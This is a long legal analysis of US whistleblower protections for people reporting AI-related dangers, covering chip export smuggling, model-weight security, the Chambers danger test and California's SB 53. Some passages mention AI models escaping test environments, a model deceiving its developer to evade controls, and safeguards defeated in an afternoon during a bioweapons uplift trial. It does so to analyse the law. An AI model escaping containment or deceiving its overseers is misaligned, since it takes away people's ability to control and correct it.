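FinCEN, the part of the Treasury that fights money laundering, has a whistleblower programme that covers four laws: the Bank Secrecy Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Trading With the Enemy Act and the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act (Ballard Spahr, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Increase Whistleblower Incentives*). It does not cover the Export Control Reform Act. Before 2018, the government brought some export cases under the emergency powers act, so the programme might have covered them. Today export violations "do not fit cleanly" within it, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The law firm that owns the site represents whistleblowers and would benefit from a new award programme, but the list of statutes supports its reading.

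FinCEN's proposed whistleblower rule also covers the Outbound Investment Security Program, according to Aminian's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections*. That programme restricts American investment in certain Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing. An analyst at a venture capital firm who reports a prohibited investment in a Chinese AI developer could therefore have a better claim to an award than a shipping clerk who reports smuggled chips.

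Congress created the programme in 2020 and widened it in 2022, but FinCEN did not propose detailed rules until 1 April 2026, according to McDermott's *FinCEN issues proposed rule to enhance whistleblower incentives and protections* (2026). Steptoe's *FinCEN Proposes a Long-Awaited AML and Sanctions Whistleblower Rule* gives 1 June as the deadline for comments. Anyone filing a report should check whether a final rule has changed the procedure. The statute itself bans retaliation, so that protection does not depend on the rule.

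The Justice Department's National Security Division encourages companies to disclose their own sanctions violations, so a worker and her employer may be preparing to report the same conduct, as Paul, Weiss' *Race to Report* points out. A worker who wants an award has reason to report quickly, because information the government already has from someone else may not count as original.

### The Justice Department's award pilot

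The Justice Department's Criminal Division started its own three-year pilot award programme in August 2024. It pays for original information about corporate crime that leads to the forfeiture of more than $1 million. A whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million in net forfeited proceeds and up to 5% of the next $400 million, for a maximum of $50 million. The department has full discretion over whether to pay anything.

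In May 2025, the division added several subjects to the pilot, including sanctions offences, government procurement fraud, and trade and customs fraud. It did not list export-control violations or the theft of trade secrets. Someone who reports smuggled chips could argue that false shipping papers are trade fraud, but the division could reasonably answer that it meant companies that cheat on import duties. The pilot also excludes people who could have received an award for the same information from another government programme, so a case involving only sanctions belongs with FinCEN.

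Because no statute created the pilot, it gives a fired worker no right to sue. The department says it may consider retaliation when deciding how leniently to treat a company. That may discourage retaliation by a large company that wants to settle, but it won't discourage retaliation by a smuggler.

### The diverted chips

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced a case they called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Investigators traced more than $50 million in funding to China and seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

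Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, over related conduct. Prosecutors allege that Gong's group bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or countries such as Thailand. At American warehouses, workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up company, "Sandkyan".

Suppose one of the warehouse workers realises what the labels are for while the illegal export is still under way. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the best office to call, because its agents can have a shipment detained before it leaves. Her report will be most useful if it gives the date of the next shipment, the serial numbers, the description on the shipping papers and the recipient's name. She does not need to prove that the chips are going to China. She should stop handling them and speak to a lawyer, because she may be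 breaking the law if she knowingly helps to pack or move goods for an illegal export.

If the warehouse then fires her, she has no claim under the Export Control Reform Act. The anti-money-laundering statute might help, because sending money into the United States to promote smuggling can be money laundering. However, the statute most clearly protects workers who report that crime within the company, which would be useless and possibly dangerous in a warehouse run by smugglers. Her argument for protection when reporting to the government would be stronger if she could also point to a sanctions violation or a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act.

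An employee of a listed company that makes servers would be better placed. If her sales director lies to a chip supplier about who the customer is, the lie may be wire fraud, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that tricking someone into a deal can be wire fraud even if the victim does not lose money on it. In this example, the supplier was paid in full but might not have sold the chips if it had known the truth. If the company also tells investors that it complies with export law, she can report a possible securities violation to the SEC and may qualify for an award.

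### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would fill much of this gap. It would require the Commerce Department to set up a secure reporting portal, decide within 60 days whether each report is credible, and investigate if it is. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and would not have to be American citizens. If their information led to a fine under the export-control law, Commerce could pay them 10 to 30% of the amount it collected.

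The bill would also forbid retaliation. A dismissed worker could sue directly in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. She would generally have six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when she learned or should have learned the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years.

The bill's definition of a whistleblower could undo part of this protection. The bill forbids employers to punish a whistleblower for reporting violations to the employer or a law enforcement agency, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary of Commerce. In *Digital Realty v. Somers*, the Supreme Court read a similar definition in the Dodd-Frank Act to exclude an employee who had reported only to his managers. A court could easily read this bill the same way, so a worker would be wise to report to Commerce before telling her manager.

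The awards also fit Operation Gatekeeper less well than they seem to, because they are a share of the fines that Commerce collects. A civil fine of twice the value of the $160 million in chips would be $320 million, and an award of 10 to 30% would be $32 million to $96 million, but a small trading company could not pay such a fine. Most of the recoverable money is in the chips and cash that investigators seized, which the government would obtain through forfeiture. The programme is meant to reward information that leads to certain forfeitures, but the bill's formula counts only fines, and it excludes fines for smuggling under the general criminal code.

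The formula works much better against a large company. In 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security about $95 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Under the bill, an insider whose information led to that penalty could have received $9.5 million to $28.5 million. Compliance and audit staff, who are often the first to see such sales, would face extra conditions. In most cases they could receive an award only if they had first told the company's senior legal or compliance officers, its audit committee or their own supervisor, and then waited 120 days. The company could keep shipping chips during that time, but the bill waives the wait if the employee reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation or that a report is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm.

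The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that the bureau's enforcement is seriously lacking and that the programme would probably pay for itself. It cites the SEC's programme, which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. Critics worry that award programmes encourage exaggerated tips and lead employees to bypass internal compliance teams. The bill addresses the first worry by requiring people seeking an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury. The volume of tips may be a bigger problem, because one or two people can send an agency thousands, as the SEC has found. The bill would let Commerce stop accepting reports from someone who has sent several that were not credible.

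The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House the next day, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Congress Docket also reports that a House committee approved a companion bill in April. In June, Kean (2026), a New Jersey congressman, proposed an amendment, *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, to add a version of the text to the House's annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld's account of the defence bill's December text describes three other chip measures but does not mention this one. The bill's protections and awards are not available until some version becomes law.

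### The poorly guarded weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the previous year about the company's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important research secrets. He first showed the memo to colleagues and some managers. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to members of the board.

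Aschenbrenner said managers were unhappy that he had gone to the board and that human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

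An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that they had not led to his departure. She also disagreed with his description of the company's security. The newspaper connected his memo to a break-in in early 2023, when a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employee discussions. OpenAI said it had dealt with that incident and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined.

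Even if the memo was the only reason for the dismissal, it is hard to find a federal statute that OpenAI would have broken, so a court would probably not have needed to decide whose account was true. Aschenbrenner reported a weakness to the board, not to the FBI, and no law required OpenAI to protect its weights to any particular standard. Sarbanes-Oxley probably did not apply because the company was private. Dodd-Frank requires a report of a securities violation to the SEC, which he had not made.

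If a statute using the contributing-factor test had covered his memo, his account of the conversation would have helped his case considerably. OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him over the shared document alone, and its earlier warning about the memo would have made that harder to prove.

The 2023 break-in at OpenAI would have been easier to report than the weak security that may have allowed it. Entering a company's systems without permission is a federal crime. The New York Times reported that OpenAI did not tell the FBI because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. An employee who reported the hacker to the FBI would have been giving truthful information about a federal offence, without having to accuse OpenAI of anything.

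A worker with the same concern today should therefore look for more than the weakness itself. She might find evidence that someone has copied the weights, or that the company has misrepresented its security to customers, investors or a federal agency. A government contract or export licence may contain security conditions, and breaking them can be a violation even if nobody steals anything. If she finds none of these, she can still tell the FBI that the weights are exposed, and its agents may well be interested, but her employer could probably fire her for it lawfully.

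Congress has considered the problem but has not yet required companies to fix it. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists two amendments that the House adopted to its version of the defence bill. One would have the Defense Department assess how well existing security frameworks protect AI data centres against foreign espionage. The other would have it issue guidance to its AI contractors on insider threats. Because the guidance would be voluntary, a contractor that ignored it would not break any rule that a worker could report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would address the problem more directly by protecting workers who report an "AI security vulnerability", whether or not the weakness breaks a law.

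## Reporting a danger that breaks no federal law

The biological weapons finding is the hardest of the six test cases. Suppose a developer's safety team asks twenty volunteers with basic science training to use a new model to plan how to produce a dangerous virus. Another twenty use only a search engine. Expert reviewers think eleven plans from the first group would probably work, compared with one from the second. The company adds safeguards, but a tester gets around them in an afternoon. Managers read the results and release the model on schedule. No federal rule forbids this, and they have not lied to anyone about it.

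An engineer who reports the finding must therefore seek protection for reporting a danger rather than a violation of law. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and the contractor statutes protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a version of this test to AI companies, but would also require a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Court decisions about federal employees are therefore the best guide to which AI warnings count as reports of a substantial and specific danger.

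### The police chief's warning

Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks and some roads around Washington. In November 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the article appeared and dismissed her the following July.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board, held that the Board had used the wrong test to reject Chambers's whistleblower claim. The Board had rejected the claim because reasonable people could disagree about how to fund the police, but that test applies to reports of gross mismanagement. A report of danger can qualify for protection even if the danger comes from a debatable policy. This helps AI workers because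 a decision to release a model is nearly always debatable.

The court listed three factors for judging a reported danger:

- how likely the harm is
- how soon it may happen
- how serious the consequences would be

The first two factors help show whether the danger is specific, and the third helps show whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

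In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to what she had told the newspaper. She had said that traffic accidents were increasing on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court held that the Act protected this statement because it identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened. Her experience in public safety also made her belief more reasonable.

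The Act did not protect Chambers's statement that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. She argued that the lack of money had caused the danger, but the court saw no danger in the budget figure itself and upheld a separate misconduct charge for disclosing it. Similarly, if an AI worker included next year's revenue forecast in a report about a dangerous model, the report might be protected, but her employer could try to punish her for disclosing the forecast.

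The Board ordered the department to reinstate Chambers in January 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

### Which dangers count

The table lists other examples from the two *Chambers* opinions. In the nuclear transport and missile cases, the employees had won only the right to have the Board consider their claims.

| What the employee reported | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agency planned to put people without suitable training in charge of safety when transporting nuclear weapons | Enough to proceed | Detailed account of the risks |
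| Workers taking missiles apart were exposed to toxic residue | Enough to proceed | The employee already had irritation and sinus infections |
| Sandblasting was making workers ill | Protected | The employee had coughed up blood |
| Body armour was too weak for the mines soldiers faced | Protected | The real threat greatly exceeded the design standard |
| The Environmental Protection Agency was not doing enough for the environment | Not protected | General criticism |

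The last example is a hypothetical from a 1978 Senate report. According to the same report, the law would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate. Both employees are worried about public safety, but the engineer has identified the part that may fail.

The Board has also refused to protect reports of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that does not involve a particular person, place or thing. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that reporting a danger that might arise only in the future was not protected.

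These rules fit ordinary hazards better than rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths, but an employee would find it much easier to report the second under the *Chambers* factors. The reactor example partly resolves this problem, because Congress wanted to protect the engineer even though a meltdown is improbable even at a badly run plant. An employee who fears a rare catastrophe should therefore describe the safeguard that has failed as well as the potential harm.

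### Applying the test to the biological weapons finding

The finding easily meets the third factor because a dangerous virus could kill many people. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe under this test, while California's AI law sets a much higher threshold.

Likelihood is harder to show. The company would say that nobody gets hurt unless a malicious person chooses to use the model, gets around the safeguards, obtains the materials and succeeds in the laboratory. It could call each step speculative.

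Her best reply is the body armour case. The armour was dangerous only if an enemy laid mines, but the Board still protected the designer because he could show what kinds of mines soldiers actually faced. A danger can therefore qualify even if it depends on someone else's hostile act. The volunteer trial shows that the model helps people with limited training, and the afternoon's work shows that the safeguards do not reliably stop them. Company records of users already asking for this kind of help would strengthen her case.

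Timing also favours her once the model is available, because someone could misuse it immediately. The company might reasonably answer that making a weapon would take months or years, but the model could help with that work from the day of release, and the company cannot recall the model if it has published the weights.

She would have a good case on these facts, although no published decision appears to have applied the test to an AI model's capabilities. Other developers' precautions also make her belief look reasonable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

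Her case would be much weaker if her only evidence were a high score on a multiple-choice biology exam, which shows that the model knows biology but not that it helps a novice do anything dangerous. It would also be weaker if the safeguards had withstood months of serious attacks, or if the company had released the model only to a few vetted laboratories.

### Applying the test to a fear of losing control

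Suppose another engineer at the company writes to an agency that "the systems we build in the next few years may escape human control". Her warning doesn't identify a system, a way for it to escape or a date, so it resembles the general criticism of the Environmental Protection Agency, even if she is right and understands the subject better than anyone who reads her letter. Bullock and Arnold expect that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not protect highly speculative fears about the future either.

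She could write a much stronger report about the next test. Models are now known to have left their test environments, since OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Suppose her company's current model has already got out of its test environment twice, and the company plans to test a more capable model next Monday in an environment with the same flaw. Like the police chief, she could then describe what happened, explain its cause and say why it is likely to happen again.

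She would still have to connect the escape to public health or safety. A model that copies another company's data may cause expensive damage without physically endangering anyone. The connection is clearer if the test network also reaches a hospital's computers, or if the test involves attacking software that controls power stations.

| Factor | Biological weapons: weak evidence | Stronger evidence | Loss of control: weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
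|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A high exam score | Novices do much better with the model, and its safeguards fail | A general argument about advanced AI | The current model has repeatedly left its test environment |
| Timing | A later model may be dangerous | The model is already public | It may happen within ten years | A riskier test starts on Monday |
| Nature of the harm | "Misuse" | Help with a virus that could kill many people | "Loss of control" | Access to equipment that keeps patients alive |

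She should also disclose the gaps in her evidence. If the model got out only because a tester deliberately left a password in the environment, omitting that would make her belief look less reasonable and could mislead the agency.

### Government evaluators and private companies

The two engineers work for a private company, so they could use this test only through the contractor statutes. A federal scientist who tests the model at CAISI can use the Whistleblower Protection Act, but an evaluator at the National Security Agency's AI Security Center would have to use the intelligence rules.

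The CAISI scientist has a different problem because the danger comes from a company, not the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices*, an informed outsider must reasonably be able to conclude that "the actions of the Government" show the violation or danger. This wording could defeat a report that is only about a developer's actions.

In *Aviles v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2015), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the Act does not protect reports of purely private wrongdoing. Jorge Aviles, a tax examiner who audited ExxonMobil, said that the Internal Revenue Service had fired him for reporting that the company had evaded more than $500 million in tax. The court reasoned that if the Act covered such reports, every disagreement between an investigator and a supervisor about a company could become a whistleblower case.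 Aviles also alleged that officials had covered up the fraud, but he gave too few details for that allegation to help his case.

The wording about government actions applies to dangers to the public as well as violations of law. The CAISI scientist could argue that a danger should be treated differently from the violation Aviles reported, and the argument has some appeal, because a deadly virus is just as dangerous whoever helped to make it. But the Federal Circuit (2022) has endorsed *Aviles* on purely private conduct. It added that reports about organisations outside the government can sometimes qualify.

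In *Covington v. Dep't of the Interior* (2023), a more encouraging decision, the Merit Systems Protection Board explained that a report about an outside body can be protected if the alleged wrongdoing affects the government's interests and good name. Cathy Covington was a forester at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which was responsible for approving timber permits on Navajo land. She had reported that the Navajo Nation's forestry department was having timber cut without the necessary contract. The Board sent her case back for a new decision.

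The scientist should therefore explain what the government has done. She might report that her director saw the trial results and told the developer that CAISI had no concerns, or that another agency is about to give the model to thousands of staff. If the developer advertises that CAISI has tested the model, she could argue that the government's reputation is at risk. Her report would be weaker if it said only that a company had released something dangerous.

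She can avoid much of this argument by going to the Commerce Department's inspector general. A separate part of the same law protects employees who lawfully disclose information to an inspector general or the Special Counsel, even if the information does not show government wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger. If she fears punishment, she should usually go to the inspector general first.

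Another provision could make her case harder. If an employee's main job is to "regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing", and she makes her report as part of her normal duties, she must show that the agency acted in reprisal for it. A CAISI scientist can argue that her job is to measure what models can do, not to investigate wrongdoing. An inspector general's investigator would find it harder to avoid this rule.

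### What "prohibited by law" means

An agency might also argue that the scientist broke its confidentiality rules. The Act does not protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", but the Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in *MacLean*.

In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal in Las Vegas, about a possible plot to hijack passenger planes. A few days later, it sent him a text message cancelling all overnight missions from the city. A supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean called the inspector general's office, but an agent there said that nothing could be done. MacLean then told a reporter about the cancellations. The TSA reversed its decision within 24 hours of the story. It fired MacLean in 2006 after learning that he was the source.

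The TSA's regulations prohibited MacLean from revealing where air marshals would be. The Court ruled for him, seven to two, because "law" in this part of the Act means a statute. If regulations counted, an agency could defeat the Act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The statute that authorised the TSA to write secrecy rules did not itself prohibit the disclosure. The two dissenting justices agreed that a regulation was not enough but thought that the statute did prohibit the disclosure.

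The government warned that the ruling would leave the confidentiality of sensitive information to the judgment of 60,000 TSA employees. The Court called this a legitimate concern but said that Congress or the president would have to address it.

So an agency handbook or a confidentiality agreement between CAISI and a developer is not a "law". However, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal criminal statute, forbids officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and it may well count as one. If the CAISI scientist gives a newspaper the full test results, she could lose her protection and face prosecution. She would be much safer giving them to the inspector general or the Special Counsel.

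If CAISI's results are classified, she is protected for disclosing them to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified them and they do not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

### Federal jobs that may lose outside protection

A rule from the federal government's personnel office (OPM, 2026) could remove some government evaluators from the Act's coverage. The rule, which took effect on 9 March 2026, creates a category for career staff who influence policy, Schedule Policy/Career. People in these jobs work at will and cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

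The Act already excluded "policy-determining" and similar positions, most of which political appointees used to hold. The new category could extend that exclusion to many more career employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), the administration's interpretation includes people who view or work with unpublished regulations, guidance or other policy proposals. A CAISI scientist who mostly tests models might fall within it if she also comments on draft guidance.

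Agencies must still forbid retaliation against these employees, but OPM says the agencies, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, will enforce the ban. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said "the whistleblower protections are there", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. The ban does exist in writing, but it is a much weaker protection because an employee who says her agency fired her for whistleblowing would have to ask that same agency to decide whether it did.

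The president has to move jobs into the new category by executive order. Unions are challenging the policy in court, as is Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which represented Chambers in her appeals. An evaluator should check whether her job has moved before she relies on the Act.

Employees outside the new category have also faced delays. From April to October 2025, after President Trump dismissed one of its members, the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals. Its judges could still hold hearings, but employees whose cases needed a decision from the Board itself had to wait.

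### When AI is part of a regulated product

Federal safety statutes protect some private-sector workers who report an AI danger, if the AI is part of a product that Congress already regulates. The statutes differ in what a worker must report to be protected.

| Setting | Employers covered | What the worker reports | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles, 49 U.S.C. 30171 | Vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealerships | A defect, a failure to meet a safety standard or a breach of reporting rules | Driving software does not recognise stopped fire engines |
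| Aviation, 49 U.S.C. 42121 | Airlines, aircraft makers, and their contractors and suppliers | A suspected violation of federal aviation safety rules | A supplier omits failed tests of an AI landing system from a certification report |
| Nuclear plants, 42 U.S.C. 5851 | Plant operators and other licence holders, and their contractors | A suspected violation of nuclear safety law | An operator uses an AI model to skip pump inspections that its licence requires |
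| Consumer products, 15 U.S.C. 2087 | Manufacturers, private labellers, distributors and retailers | A suspected violation of consumer product safety law | A company conceals that a home robot's AI can overheat its battery |
| Workplaces, 29 U.S.C. 660(c) | Most private employers | A hazard to workers | An AI-controlled warehouse robot does not stop when someone is in its path |

The vehicle statute is the most useful for a danger that breaks no specific rule, because it lets workers report safety defects. Under federal vehicle law, these include design or performance problems that create an unreasonable risk of an accident, even if no standard mentions them. The Department of Transportation can also pay an award if the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

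A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows how software could create a danger without breaking a federal law. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software then directed it to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a crash.

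An engineer who found this problem before the accident could have reported it as a defect, even though no federal standard covered what a driverless car should do when a person is trapped underneath it. Cruise filed the recall itself, so it would have struggled to argue that the vehicle statute did not apply to it.

After the crash, an employee would also have had a violation to report. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and Cruise's first reports did not mention that the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety agency. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

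Consumer product law can also turn a danger into a violation. A manufacturer must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The engineer who discovers the home robot's battery problem may have no violation to report at first, but she will have one if her managers decide to keep the problem secret.

The workplace statute requires even less. Employers have a general duty to protect their workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, so the warehouse worker does not have to find a regulation about AI. But the statute protects her only for reporting a danger to people at work, and she would have no claim under it if the same robot endangered only customers.

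Workers have no equivalent protection when they report dangers in some regulated products. Congress has protected those who report unsafe food to the Food and Drug Administration, but not those who report unsafe medical devices. An engineer who warns the agency that an AI scanner misses tumours would therefore have to rely on another statute, such as the False Claims Act if the company has deceived Medicare.

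### General-purpose models

Whether these laws cover an AI model can depend on how people use it. If a carmaker builds a developer's model into its driving system, the developer may count as a parts supplier, because the road safety agency treats software as vehicle equipment. An employee who reports that the model mistakes cyclists for road signs could then use the vehicle statute. She could not use it if she reports that the model's chatbot version helps people make a virus, because that is not a vehicle defect.

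The other safety statutes do not cover the chatbot either. It is not an aircraft system or part of a nuclear plant, and a model that people use over the internet is probably not an "article" or a component of one, as consumer product law requires. The workplace statute would cover careless handling of viruses in the developer's own laboratory while it checked the model's advice, but not the danger the model created for people outside the laboratory.

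No federal agency has the power to decide whether a general-purpose model is safe enough to release, so the engineer with the biological weapons finding has no regulator's safety rules to cite. Unless her employer is a federal contractor, no federal employment statute clearly prevents it from firing her for reporting the finding.

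## State laws that protect a report to a federal agency

California and New York both forbid employers to punish workers for certain reports to government agencies, including federal ones. A worker who writes to CAISI or calls the FBI can therefore have a claim under state law even if no federal statute covers her. Because most of the major AI developers are in California, state law currently offers many AI employees the protection that best fits their situation, though Congress could override it.

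California has both a general whistleblower law and one written for AI companies, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Several more companies have probably qualified since then with newer models.

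### Who can use SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this causes death, injury or property loss
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
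- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Someone who tests models for biological risks clearly qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading would also include anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights can lead to property loss. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies. Both readings generally exclude contractors, although companies often hire them to test models.

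### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A covered employee can report information if she has reasonable cause to believe that it shows a breach of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk that creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

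- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The threshold is high for a whistleblower law. A danger to 40 people does not meet it, nor does one that might kill hundreds in separate accidents. A cyberattack of any size does not count if a person directs it. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information publicly available in a substantially similar form.

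The billion-dollar alternative may not protect an employee who fears only financial damage. If she fears that a model will escape and destroy a bank's records, she could show a catastrophic risk from the financial damage alone, but she would still have to show a danger to public health or safety, and a court might find none.

### What counts as "a federal authority"

Outside the company, SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to California's attorney general or "a federal authority". The law does not define that phrase, but its ordinary meaning is broad. A report to CAISI should qualify more easily under SB 53 than under Sarbanes-Oxley, because SB 53 does not require the agency to regulate anyone or investigate crimes. A report to a single member of Congress is less clearly protected, because one legislator may not be an "authority".

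The list omits the California Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 makes it responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents. A covered employee who wants to warn the office about a danger should also send the report to the attorney general or a federal agency. The attorney general can pass an employee's report on to the federal government, and California's public records law does not require the state to release it.

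A protected report may not lead to any action. The Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report inside the company to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list newspapers as recipients. It bans confidentiality agreements only if they block reports to the recipients it lists or reports protected by the state's general whistleblower law, though Bloomberg Government describes it as banning agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly.

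### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

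A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported fear can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies her and fires her.

If a covered employee sues over retaliation, SB 53 applies the contributing-factor test. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary relief could matter more to her than the final judgment, which may take years, as it did for Teresa Chambers.

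It is less clear whether a worker can recover damages under California's AI law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that workers can seek damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for providing neither compensatory nor punitive damages and for setting no deadline to sue. The law's text mentions injunctions and legal fees but not damages, although it preserves remedies under other state laws. A careful lawyer would therefore add a claim under the state's general whistleblower law wherever the facts allow.

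SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures such as not publishing or not following a safety framework, but not to retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum state penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

### The late amendments

An earlier version of the bill protected more people. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it barred developers from retaliating against "an employee" who reported a critical risk, whatever the employee's job. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

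One defence of the narrower wording is that the people responsible for these risks can judge them best, so their reports should be better informed. The Institute for Law & AI lists this as an advantage, though it criticises the limit overall. The defence isn't very persuasive, because the reasonable-cause test already screens out badly informed reports. An engineer from another team who has read the full test results may understand the danger as well as the people who ran the test, but the amended law denies her protection because of her job.

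Supporters can point more persuasively to California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves for everyone else who reports a violation of the act.

### Any employee can report a violation

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, it protects reports of violations of state or federal statutes, and of local, state or federal rules. Employees can report to any government or law enforcement agency. The section does not protect reports of dangers that involve no such violation.

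Section 1102.5 became much more useful to AI workers when SB 53 created new violations for them to report. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its published framework, so skipping a promised safety test can now violate California law even if it breaks no federal rule. Any of the developer's California employees could report this to the FBI, CAISI or the FTC and rely on section 1102.5. A California court can protect the employee even though the FTC generally can't.

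Poorly guarded weights can also involve a violation of state law. A large developer's framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights. An employee who shares the concern in Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo could compare the framework with the company's practices and report any difference. If the framework accurately describes weak security, she probably has no violation to report.

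SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee does not have to show that the company misled a customer or investor, as she would have to under the FTC Act or securities law.

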